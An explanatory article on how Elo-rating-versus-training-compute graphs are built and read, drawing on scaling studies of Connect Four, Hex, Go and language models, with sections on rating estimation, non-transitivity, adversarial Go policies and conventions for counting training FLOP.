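# Elo ratings plotted against training compute: how the graphs are made and what they show about AI progress

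## What a plot of rating against compute shows

An Elo rating measures how strong a player is relative to other players. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess, and people who build game-playing programs and language models now use it too. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce an AI system. A standard way to show progress in AI is to plot rating on the vertical axis against training compute on the horizontal axis. The points often lie close to a straight line, which rises by a fixed number of rating points for every tenfold increase in compute. Researchers treat the slope of that line as the gain in rating from a bigger training run, and some of them extend the line to guess how systems would rate if trained with more compute than anyone has yet used.

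In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained agents to play Connect Four, in which players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to line up four. They used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves and learns from games against itself. They varied the size of the network and the amount of training, repeated each run six times from different random starting points, and rated the resulting 1,326 agents from matches among them. On their graph, the best agents at each level of compute lie along a straight line that rises by about 220 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The line flattens near perfect play, where there is little room to improve.

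The horizontal axis counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a neural network performs. Which operations to include is partly a matter of convention. Neumann and Gros count those used in the games that an agent plays against itself, and leave out the much smaller number used to update the network afterwards. Play-time compute, the operations that a trained agent uses to choose a move, is a separate quantity. In the main experiment, every agent searched up to 300 simulated continuations per move, though larger networks used more operations for each one.

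### The rating axis

Elo ratings get their meaning from a formula that turns the gap between two players into a prediction. If player i has rating r_i and player j has rating r_j, then

expected score of i = 1/(1 + 10^((r_j - r_i)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points give 76%, and 400 points give 91%, which is odds of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again. Neumann and Gros mention an agent almost 1,200 points below a perfect Connect Four solver, which should therefore win about one game in a thousand.

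The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding the same constant to every rating changes no prediction, and whoever draws the graph has to choose where to put zero. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. It set perfect play at zero, so weaker agents have negative ratings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) set zero at an agent that acts at random. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a benchmark that ranks AI models by the things they build, centres its ratings on 1,000. A rating of 1,300 on one of these scales therefore can't be compared with a rating of 1,300 on another. Slopes are safer to compare, because adding a constant moves a line up or down without changing its slope.

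There is an older way to write the same prediction, and it makes the arithmetic of compute much easier. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each player a positive number, a strength, and predicts

expected score of i = strength_i/(strength_i + strength_j)

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) offers a lottery as an interpretation. Each player holds a number of tickets equal to its strength, and a single draw picks the winner. A player with three tickets beats a player with one ticket three times in four.

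The two formulas agree if a rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, plus a constant. In that case 10^((r_j - r_i)/400) equals strength_j/strength_i, and the Elo formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula. An Elo rating is therefore strength on a logarithmic scale, just as decibels measure sound power on a logarithmic scale. Both formulas assume that one number per player is enough to predict results, which fails when A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

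### From slope to win rate

Suppose that ratings rise by c points for every tenfold increase in training compute C. The line has the equation

r = c × log10(C) + constant

and by the definition of strength it is also true that

r = 400 × log10(strength) + constant.

Set the two right-hand sides equal and divide by 400. The logarithm of strength is then c/400 times the logarithm of compute, plus a constant, which is another way of writing

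strength ∝ C^(c/400).

So a straight line on this kind of graph is a power law in strength, and its exponent, the compute exponent, is the slope divided by 400. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and the constants cancel:

expected score of i = 1/(1 + (C_j/C_i)^(c/400)).

If both agents' ratings fall on the line, their expected scores against each other depend only on the ratio of their training compute. An agent with twice its opponent's compute has the same expected score whether both used very little compute or a huge amount.

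The base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.301, so doubling compute adds about 30% as many rating points as increasing it tenfold. The numbers for four slopes are below.

| Slope (Elo points per tenfold compute) | Compute exponent | Elo points per doubling | Expected score against an opponent with half the compute | Compute advantage that gives odds of ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 30 | 54% | 10,000 times |
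| 220 | 0.55 | 66 | 59% | 66 times |
| 400 | 1 | 120 | 67% | 10 times |
| 500 | 1.25 | 151 | 70% | 6.3 times |

At a slope of 400, strength is proportional to compute, so an agent with twice the compute of its opponent wins two games in three. Jones attached this rule of thumb to his Hex results, but he measured a slope of 500, at which twice the compute wins 70% of games and about 1.74 times the compute is enough to win two in three. Neumann and Gros noticed that the rule corresponds to an exponent of 1, while Jones's graph implies roughly 1.3. The discrepancy matters little over one doubling, but with a thousandfold difference in compute, a slope of 400 gives odds of 1,000 to one and a slope of 500 about 5,600 to one.

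The last column of the table shows the differences between slopes more clearly than the win rates do. Raising the slope from 100 to 500 increases the expected score after one doubling of compute only from 54% to 70%, but it reduces the compute advantage needed for a lopsided contest from a factor of ten thousand to about six.

### Why the compute axis is logarithmic

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP is as wide as the step from 10^18 to 10^19. One reason to use this axis is that it makes the smaller runs easier to tell apart. The runs behind Zheng and colleagues' rating lines range from 10^15 to 10^19 FLOP, and on a linear axis ten centimetres long, every run up to 10^17 would fall within the first millimetre.

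Because the compute axis is logarithmic, a straight line means that equal gains in rating require multiplying compute by equal factors. At 220 points per tenfold increase in compute, each gain of 100 points requires 2.85 times as much compute, and a gain of 500 points requires about 190 times as much. On an ordinary axis, the same data would form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. A developer that adds a fixed amount of compute every year would see its ratings rise more and more slowly along this line, while one that multiplies its compute by a fixed factor every year would see steady gains.

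Whether a straight line on this plot shows diminishing returns depends on how progress is measured. In Elo points the returns do diminish, but Elo is a logarithmic measure of strength. At a slope of 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, doubling compute doubles strength, and at steeper slopes strength grows faster than compute. The win rate against a fixed opponent improves less and less as it nears 100%. If an agent starts level with its opponent and the slope is 400, ten times the compute raises its expected score from 50% to 91%, a hundred times to 99%, and a thousand times to 99.9%.

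Fogelson and colleagues see this as the central difficulty in reading such graphs, because the scales suit different practical questions. Strength has no ceiling in a game without draws, whereas a win rate can never pass 100%. In their example, chess engines may keep improving against one another for many orders of magnitude of compute, but a budget smartphone already beats the world champion, so the extra compute no longer matters for beating humans. If ratings follow a straight line on the graph and one developer's compute exceeds another's by a growing factor, the gap between their ratings widens without limit, even as both approach a perfect score against the same human. Whether the leader is "further ahead" therefore depends on whether the comparison is based on play against the rival or against the human.

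### The frontier

Jones found that each of his training runs traced a rough S-shape rather than the straight line. The agent starts at the level of random play, improves, and then levels off. Small networks improve and level off with less compute, but large ones reach higher ratings. If every point from every run went into one fit, the slope would depend heavily on how many plateaued or half-trained agents were in the data.

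Researchers fit the frontier, the set of systems that no other system matches with the same compute or less. They find it by moving along the graph from left to right and keeping a system only if it has a higher rating than every system before it. As compute grows, the frontier usually passes from one network size to the next. The systems on it have rarely stopped improving. The Connect Four agents kept improving well after they reached the frontier, but by then a larger network could have made better use of the extra compute.

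Because the frontier is drawn from the highest ratings, a single run with a lucky random seed can define it. Neumann and Gros checked for this by averaging the curves of repeated runs before drawing the frontier, and found the same scaling. Zheng and colleagues avoid relying on single best runs. For each compute budget, they train networks of several sizes, ten times each, fit a parabola to rating against size, and take its peak as the best achievable rating.

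Even a frontier is straight over only part of its length. Jones describes his with three pieces: a floor where there is too little compute for any agent to play better than random, an incline, and a ceiling at perfect play. The slope of 500 applies only to the incline. A graph whose points all lie on the incline doesn't show where the ceiling is.

### Controlled experiments, scatters and calendar dates

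Three kinds of graph go by much the same description, and a straight line means something different in each.

In a controlled scaling experiment, one team trains many systems by one method and varies only their size and the length of their training. Everything else stays the same, so the slope answers a causal question: how much stronger would this method's product be with ten times the compute? The team can also test its answer. Zheng and colleagues trained agents on two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and manufactured contests between them by giving every agent the same set of game instances and awarding each instance to the agent with the higher score. For Starpilot their fitted line was

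Elo = 241 × log10(C) - 3186

and for Craftax the slope was 224. They fitted lines to runs of up to 10^17 FLOP and then trained at ten and a hundred times that amount. At ten times, the Starpilot line predicted a rating of 1,152 and the best agents reached 1,111. At a hundred times it predicted 1,393 and the agents reached 1,312. A miss of 80 points is worth about 11 percentage points of win rate, which is decent for so long a reach, though the Craftax prediction at a hundred times overshot by almost exactly as much, a hint that the true relation may bend slightly below the line.

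A line from a controlled experiment can't be assumed to hold for other methods or games. Jones used AlphaZero, as did Neumann and Gros, but the slopes in the two studies differ by a factor of more than two.

An observational scatter plot compares systems that different developers built at different times by different methods. It is the only option for commercial large language models, since outsiders cannot retrain them at a range of sizes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) covers 77 public models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that share a recipe and differ in scale. Its vertical axis is a composite of benchmark scores rather than an Elo rating, but the lesson also applies to Elo plots. Within a family, capability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. The lines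 differed between families because some recipes produce more capability from the same compute. A single line fitted to all the models mixes the effects of compute and recipe, and its slope need not match that of any family.

As a made-up example of the distortion, suppose that every method gains 220 Elo points from each tenfold increase in training compute, and that each time developers build a system with ten times the compute, they have also found methods that get three times as much out of every operation. Effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, then rises thirtyfold per step. The plot will have a slope of about 325 points per tenfold increase in training compute, and anyone who reads that as the return on compute alone will overestimate the return by almost half. The return can also be underestimated if developers use the newest methods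 mostly in small models, because the left side of the graph then rises and the line flattens.

The LessWrong forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares training compute with the length of task that a language model can complete half the time. According to the post, this length grows fivefold when developers increase compute tenfold "while simultaneously increasing algorithmic efficiency by some unknown amount". A commenter pointed out that two models with heavy reinforcement learning, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lie above a line through the older GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Plotting only total compute on the horizontal axis hides this difference in training.

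The third kind of graph plots rating against release date instead of compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, from its release date, and then predicts benchmark scores from the rating. Release dates are public, whereas developers of proprietary models often keep their compute secret. The frontier on such a graph consists of the systems that were rated higher than everything else released by the same date.

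But a plot against date combines the effects of everything that changed over time. If ratings climb 220 points a year, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 220 points, then effective compute must be growing tenfold a year. The graph would look the same whether that growth came entirely from larger training budgets, entirely from better methods, or from both, with each contributing a factor of about three. These possibilities lead to different forecasts. If developers stopped enlarging their training runs, the line against date would level off in the first case and continue unchanged in the second. The controlled relation between rating and compute would stay the same in both.

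## How ratings are computed, and when they mislead

The ratings on the vertical axis are estimated from game results by finding the ratings that would have made those results most probable. This works well when the players behave as the Elo formula assumes, but it usually produces plausible-looking ratings even when they don't.

### From a table of results to a rating

Suppose that A, B and C play 100 games per pair. A beats B 60–40, B beats C 70–30, and A beats C 80–20. For any trial set of ratings, the Elo formula gives a probability p that A beats B in a single game. The probability of the 60 wins and 40 losses, in the order they happened, is then p^60 × (1 - p)^40. Multiplying the terms for all three matches gives the likelihood of the trial ratings. It is easier to work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

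log-likelihood = sum over i and j of (wins of i over j) × log(expected score of i against j)

A draw counts as half a win for each side. The fitted ratings maximize this sum over all games at once.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that, at the maximum, each player's expected total score equals their actual total. Here A scored 140 points, B 110 and C 50. If all three ratings start at zero, each player's expected total is 100, so A's rating must rise a lot, B's must rise a little and C's must fall. Newton's method, which sizes each correction by the steepness of the expected score, moves the ratings to 93, 23 and -116 in one step. A's expected total is now 137, still slightly low. After a few more steps the ratings settle at 103, 26 and -129, and all three expected totals match the actual ones.

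| Match | Result | Gap implied by that match alone | Fitted gap | Standard error of the fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 60–40 | 70 | 77 | 30 |
| B–C | 70–30 | 147 | 155 | 32 |
| A–C | 80–20 | 241 | 231 | 33 |

No set of ratings can reproduce all three results, because the gaps from A to B and from B to C add up to less than the gap from A to C, so the fit spreads the disagreement over the three matches. The standard error is the typical size of the error from playing a limited number of games. A's lead over B is 77 points, with a 95% interval from about 18 to 136, so 300 games are only just enough to show that A is stronger. Including the games against C reduces the standard error of A's lead from 35 points to 30.

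Halving the standard error takes four times as many games. Jones had each pair of his Hex agents play 1,024 games, and those games alone bring the error in the rating gap down to about 11 points for two evenly matched agents. A game in which one side has an expected score of 99% gives only about one twenty-fifth as much information about the gap as a game between equals.

Arpad Elo's own method doesn't need a complete table. After each game it applies the rule

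new rating = old rating + K × (actual score - expected score)

where K is typically 16 or 32. With K at 32 and the ratings above, A gains 12.5 points for beating B and drops 19.5 for losing. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this is a form of gradient descent: each game moves the ratings a small step in the direction that makes its result more probable. But the outcome depends on the order of the games, recent games count for more, and the ratings never settle. If a player of constant strength keeps playing opponents whose ratings stay fixed, its own rating wanders around the right value with a standard deviation of about 53 points at K = 32, and 37 at K = 16.

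Giving old games less weight makes sense for people, because their skill changes. A saved copy of a neural network doesn't change, so its first game is as informative as its last. Neumann and Gros therefore rated their agents with BayesElo, a program by Rémi Coulom that calculates all the ratings at once from the full set of results.

### What the results leave open

Elo ratings have no fixed zero, so ratings from pools of players that never meet cannot be compared. Suppose two laboratories each rate 20 agents, and no agent from one ever plays an agent from the other. Adding 500 points to every rating in one laboratory would not change the likelihood of any result, so nobody can tell from the results which laboratory has the stronger agents. A single agent that plays in both pools links the scales, but any error in its two ratings shifts every comparison between the laboratories.

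Jones had seven such pools, because agents trained on different sizes of Hex board can't play one another. He linked them through MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and fixed MoHex's rating at zero on every board. A rating of -500 therefore means an expected score of about 5% against perfect play, whatever the board size. The link adds some error, because his best agents each played 128 games against MoHex, which is only enough to place each agent's rating to within about 31 points.

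If a player loses every game, its fitted rating is minus infinity, because lowering the rating always makes the results more probable. After 100 straight losses, one can reasonably conclude only that the player is more than about 600 points weaker than its opponent. A common remedy is to add an imaginary draw to the results, but the gap then depends on how many games were played. It is about 920 points after 100 losses and about 1,320 after 1,000. More generally, ratings are finite only if, however the players are split into two groups, each group has won or drawn at least one game against the other.

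Neumann and Gros met this problem when they rated their Connect Four agents only on matches against a perfect solver. Several weak agents never won a game, so they received ratings of minus infinity and dropped out of the comparison. To include them, Neumann and Gros built a series of weakened solvers. The solver grades each legal move by how soon it leads to a forced win or loss. The weakened versions pick moves at random, favouring those with higher grades, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly. Raising the temperature from zero to a very high value takes the solver from perfect play to completely random moves. The weakened solvers covered the full range of the trained agents' strength. When Neumann and Gros recomputed the ratings without any games between two trained agents, the slope of rating against network size barely changed.

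Ladders also reduce the number of games needed. Measuring a gap of 1,200 points to within 30 points takes about 34,000 games if the two players meet directly, because the weaker one hardly ever wins. Splitting the gap into six steps of 200 points takes about 1,100 games per step, or 6,600 in total. But this assumes that the gaps between neighbouring players add up to the gap between top and bottom.

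### Ceilings and draws

Ratings level off near perfect play because no player can expect more than half the points against a perfect opponent over two games with the sides swapped. When Neumann and Gros fitted rating against network size for Connect Four, they left out agents rated within 10 Elo points of the perfect solver, a difference of about 1.4 percentage points in expected score. Including those agents would have flattened the fitted line.

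In chess the ceiling affects ratings earlier, because strong players often draw. Each draw pulls the score towards 50% and the rating gap towards zero.

| Share of games drawn | Best possible score for the stronger player | Largest possible rating gap | Gap if the stronger player wins three-quarters of the decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | unlimited | 191 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 | 89 |
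| 90% | 55% | 35 | 17 |
| 99% | 50.5% | 3.5 | 1.7 |

So two engines can differ greatly in the share of decisive games they win and still have almost the same rating. Draw rates near the top of chess appear to be in the lower half of this table. A contributor to the TalkChess forum thread *Perfect play* puts the rate at 90% in the final of a leading engine tournament, even though the organisers choose unbalanced openings. Correspondence players consult engines for days over each move, and their world championship that began in 2022 had 126 draws and no decisive games, according to a post in the Lichess thread *ELO rating*.

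Estimates of the ceiling on chess ratings are rough. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that chess is a draw with perfect play and that ratings will top out at around 4000, but his article is an opinion piece based largely on a conversation with ChatGPT. One of his readers extrapolated from draw rates and got 3700 to 3800. Estimates in the thread *Perfect play* range from 3800 to 5000. Contributors there also noted that related engines tend to evaluate positions similarly and draw more often, which would make an extrapolation from their games too low. One of them, the chess programmer H. G. Muller, adds that even a draw rate of 100% would show only that neither side's mistakes were large enough to lose, not that play was perfect. A flattening curve of chess ratings is therefore weak evidence that the engines have stopped improving.

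### When one number is not enough

The Elo formula assumes that, for any three players, the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C equals the gap from A to C. Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win rates exactly only if this holds for every trio. In the worked example, the gap measured in direct matches differed from the sum by more than 20 points, but the standard error of that sum is about 68 points, so the results are consistent with the assumption.

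Rock-paper-scissors violates the assumption that a single rating per player can predict results. If one player always chooses rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, each always beats one opponent and always loses to the other. Their total scores are equal, so their ratings are too, and the Elo formula predicts a 50% chance of winning for each player in matches whose results are certain.

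Adding a second scissors player makes the predictions worse. Rock now has two opponents it always beats, and paper has two it always loses to. The fit puts rock 92 points above zero and paper 92 below, which predicts that rock will beat paper 74% of the time, although it actually loses every game. With ten scissors players, the prediction rises to about 99%. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that anyone can inflate a player's rating by entering more copies of an opponent it beats. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that the copies don't have to be exact. This matters for scaling experiments, whose pools consist largely of snapshots from similar training runs. The extra copies do no harm if the gaps add up properly, but if there are cycles, the ratings depend on how many snapshots of each kind the researchers happened to save.

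Real programs do form cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues examined results from seven variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older Go program called Zen. A variant that relied on a network to evaluate positions beat one that relied on a network to choose moves in 70% of games. The move-choosing variant beat Zen every time, yet Zen beat the position-evaluating variant in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to all eight programs gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. Adding two numbers per program to describe its place in a cycle gave the right favourite in all three.

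Ratings can mislead even without a cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo*, show that Elo can rank players wrongly when A beats B, B beats C, and A also beats C. Suppose that, in the worked example, B now beats both A and C by 55–45, while A beats C 95–5. The totals are still 140 for A, 110 for B and 50 for C, so the fitted ratings are unchanged. A is still 77 points ahead of B, even though B won both its matches, because A beat C by such a large margin.

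Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player a strength and a consistency, which determines how reliably the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. When they hid a fifth of the results in tables from a range of games, their model generally predicted the hidden results better than Elo did, especially in strongly cyclic games such as Blotto, in which players divide troops among battlefields. They also fitted the model to 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million tournament games of the strategy video game StarCraft II. Both sets of results were largely free of cycles, chess more so than StarCraft.

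*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that cycles are rare among strong players. It describes a game as a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the number of cycles at that strength. Very bad players lose to everyone, very good ones beat nearly everyone, and most of the rock-paper-scissors behaviour happens in between.

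Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can be extremely wide, with Go containing a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player uses its early stones to spell out an identifying number, and a prearranged table then determines which one resigns. The construction shows that the rules allow such a cycle, though nobody trying to win would play this way.

The evidence for the narrow top comes from experiments and records of human games. For most of the games they studied, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 agents by running search programs at different depths with different random seeds, including some programs that tried to lose. The groups of agents that beat one another in cycles were largest at middling strength and shrank towards both ends. Full-size Go was too large for this, so they used a 3×3 board. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*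 (2021) finds a similar shape in human games from two online chess servers. *JiangJun* (2023) finds it in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where cycles are most common among players who win 40% to 60% of their games.

If cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A really are rarer among the strongest agents, Elo ratings should be most reliable for those agents, which matter most for extrapolating a scaling line. But the agents in these experiments were general players of varying quality, and none had trained to beat one particular opponent.

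### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained that kind of agent in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. It could also query KataGo's network to anticipate the replies. The adversary used less than 14% as much training compute as KataGo and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs.

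The adversary wins with one trick, which is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a group of the adversary's stones and then capture the ring. KataGo does not detect the threat in time. Giving KataGo more compute during play helps only partly. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Human experts have learned to use the same trick.

No single rating can describe this adversary. A fit to its games against KataGo alone would place it about 600 points above KataGo, while a fit to its games against amateurs would place it below them. Wang and colleagues see this cycle as a challenge to the spinning-top picture, because one of its members is a superhuman program. One could reply that the adversary is a weak player, so the cycle passes through the wide part of the top. Either way, a rating on a graph summarises results against the opponents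 in the pool, and does not limit how badly a player may do against an opponent outside it.

A pool of agents that all learned by playing themselves is especially likely to miss such a weakness, because none of them might ever try the winning trick. Neumann and Gros raise this concern about pools whose members share a restricted set of strategies, and it was one reason they rated their agents against the ladder of solvers. Including agents from different developers doesn't guarantee that a pool will reveal the weakness. The adversary also won some games against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts using its trick consistently beat many of them.

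Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already begun to start a small fraction of its training games from positions featuring the ring trick. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but after further training, using 8% as much compute as the defence had taken, the adversary won 92% of games. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating positions stops it from recovering. An attack exploiting this won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, though it worked less well against deeper search.

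The next experiment had nine rounds, in which the defender and the attacker took turns training against each other. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games against earlier attackers. But a new attacker, which had seen none of the intermediate defenders and used less than 5% of the final defender's training compute, beat it 81% of the time when the defender searched 512 positions per move. Search protected the defender more in this experiment, and the same attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 positions. However, the last attacker from the nine rounds, trained with 26% of the defender's training compute, still won 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move.

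The last attempted repair changed the network design. KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore evaluate a large ring incorrectly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but an adapted version of the ring attack beat it in 78% of games.

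All the repairs made new attacks harder to find. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes little compute, but finding new attacks to train on takes much more. In the arms race, the attackers used 18 times as much compute as the defenders. A program's record against known attackers therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will do against a new one.

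## How training compute is counted

The training compute on these graphs is usually an estimate, because few developers publish the number of operations in a training run. Researchers calculate it from the size of the network and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran.

### Two standard estimates

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a forward pass the network turns its input into a prediction, and each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. Adding the two gives

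C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the network rereads it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

This formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, so N should include only the parameters used for each token. If the model above used a tenth of its parameters per token, the total would fall to 1.2 × 10^23.

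The formula can also overcount the training compute of small models. *Estimation*, which sets out the rules for the research organisation Epoch AI's public database of AI models, uses the original Transformer as an example. This 2017 translation network, whose design most language models have inherited, had about 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens in training, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Adding up the operations layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from the tables that convert words into lists of numbers, which hold about 62 million parameters but require no arithmetic.

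The other standard estimate starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* applies the method to ImageGPT, an OpenAI model that generates pictures pixel by pixel. OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of computing on a single V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, and at 50% it would be 1.35 × 10^22. The peak speed is also an assumption, because it depends on how many bits the chip used to store each number, which OpenAI didn't report.

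Epoch AI tried both methods on a few models with enough published detail and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.7 at most. It prefers to count operations where possible because developers seldom report utilisation. When it analysed the causes of growth in training compute, it had utilisation figures for only 22 models.

Counting conventions also cause some confusion. Some authors count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation rather than two, which halves their totals. A FLOP count also does not account for precision, so a calculation with 16-bit numbers counts the same as one with 32-bit numbers.

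Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they could be. The last column below converts each error range into rating points, using the Connect Four slope of 220.

| Grade | 90% interval | Typical case | Equivalent error in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times too high or low | Developer reports everything, or everything except utilisation | 105 points |
| Likely | 10 times | Number format also unknown | 220 points |
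| Speculative | 31 times | Training time and hardware pieced together from indirect reports | 328 points |

GPT-4 belongs in the last row of the table. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training it took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, with an uncertainty interval from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26. Errors this large can scatter the points around a fitted line and also change its slope.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits curves of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses them to find the compute that would explain the model's scores. These estimates don't belong on a graph of capability against compute, because the method puts the point near the trend line whatever the true compute is. Epoch AI labels these estimates so that researchers can exclude them.

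### Counting self-play

The 6 × N × D formula assumes that the training data already exists. AlphaZero creates its data by playing against itself, and it searches before every move. Neumann and Gros therefore use

C = S × T × F × D

where S is the number of optimisation steps (updates to the network), T the number of simulated continuations per move, F the cost of one forward pass, and D the number of new positions the agent must play through before each update.

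With Neumann and Gros's settings, most of the training compute goes to playing games. The program keeps the latest 65,536 positions and replaces each one after ten updates, so about 6,550 new positions arrive per update. At 300 simulations per position, generating them takes about 1.97 million forward passes. Each update then trains the network on a batch of 1,024 positions. That is about 1,920 forward passes in play for each backward pass in learning, which Neumann and Gros give as roughly 2,000. Over the 10,000 updates of a full run, an agent makes about 2 × 10^10 forward passes. For a small network that needs 100,000 FLOP per pass, the total is 2 × 10^15 FLOP.

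Leaving out the updates barely changes this total. Even if learning from a position takes as much compute as three forward passes, as in the language-model formula, the updates add only 0.16%. The total is slightly too high because the search finishes early near the end of games, when few continuations remain.

Backward passes make up two-thirds of the operations in language-model pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The Connect Four total leaves them out and counts only the computation the agent uses to choose moves. Doubling the simulations per move would therefore double an AlphaZero agent's training compute without giving it any more positions to learn from. A language model's equivalent of those games is text, mostly written by people, and their writing adds no FLOP to the total.

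Within one study, the counting convention may not matter much. If Neumann and Gros had counted only the updates, every total would be about 640 times smaller. Their line would move 2.8 orders of magnitude to the left but keep the same slope, because the ratio of play to learning is the same for all their network sizes. But when an AlphaZero agent and a language model are plotted on the same compute axis, their relative positions depend heavily on what the totals include.

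The distinction also affects estimates of how fast training runs are growing. Epoch AI left two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, out of its 2024 trend for the largest training runs because most of their compute went into generating games. The estimated growth in compute after 2018 is 4.2-fold a year without them and 3.3-fold with them, because their very large totals just before 2018 make the later growth look slower.

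### What language-model totals leave out

Training a language model increasingly resembles training a self-play program. In reinforcement learning after pre-training, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Writing the answers takes compute, just as playing the games does, but many totals omit this phase. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, the further training of a pre-trained model, in a separate column. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who forecast agent abilities from Arena ratings, count only pre-training. The omission matters little on a logarithmic axis while the later phase is small. Reinforcement learning that uses 10% as much compute as pre-training shifts a model by 0.04 orders of magnitude, while an equal amount shifts it by 0.3.

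A similar question is whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which one model writes for another to learn from. The European Commission (2025) had to answer this in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, because the Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute. For most general-purpose models, the guidelines count only operations that contribute directly to updating the parameters. But to decide whether a model belongs in the Act's highest-risk class, developers must count nearly everything that improved its abilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data or run safety evaluations doesn't count.

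The narrower definition would exclude almost all the compute that Neumann and Gros count for an AlphaZero agent, and the broader one would include it.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, makes the small model seem to have needed less compute than it did. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a large model and then 10^23 to distil it into a small one. If the small model's total excludes the large model's training, the graph may show it reaching the frontier with about 1% of the compute its abilities depended on. Distilled models are difficult to exclude from a graph because developers often don't disclose how they made their models.

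### Adjusting for small models with a lot of data

For any training compute budget, one combination of model size and amount of data gives the best predictions. Developers often choose a smaller model and more data instead, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once people start using it. This "overtraining" uses more compute than the model's quality required, so the model appears further to the right on the graph than an equally good model trained with the best combination.

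Pimpale and colleagues correct for this with *scaled FLOP*, the smallest amount of compute that should produce an equally good model. They use a formula by Hoffmann and colleagues that predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again parameters and tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to training runs. The correction calculates the loss for the model's actual size and data, then finds the N and D that give the same loss with the smallest 6 × N × D.

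A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has a raw total of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), a model with 26 billion parameters trained on 2.3 trillion tokens would have the same loss. That gives a scaled total of 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, half the raw total.

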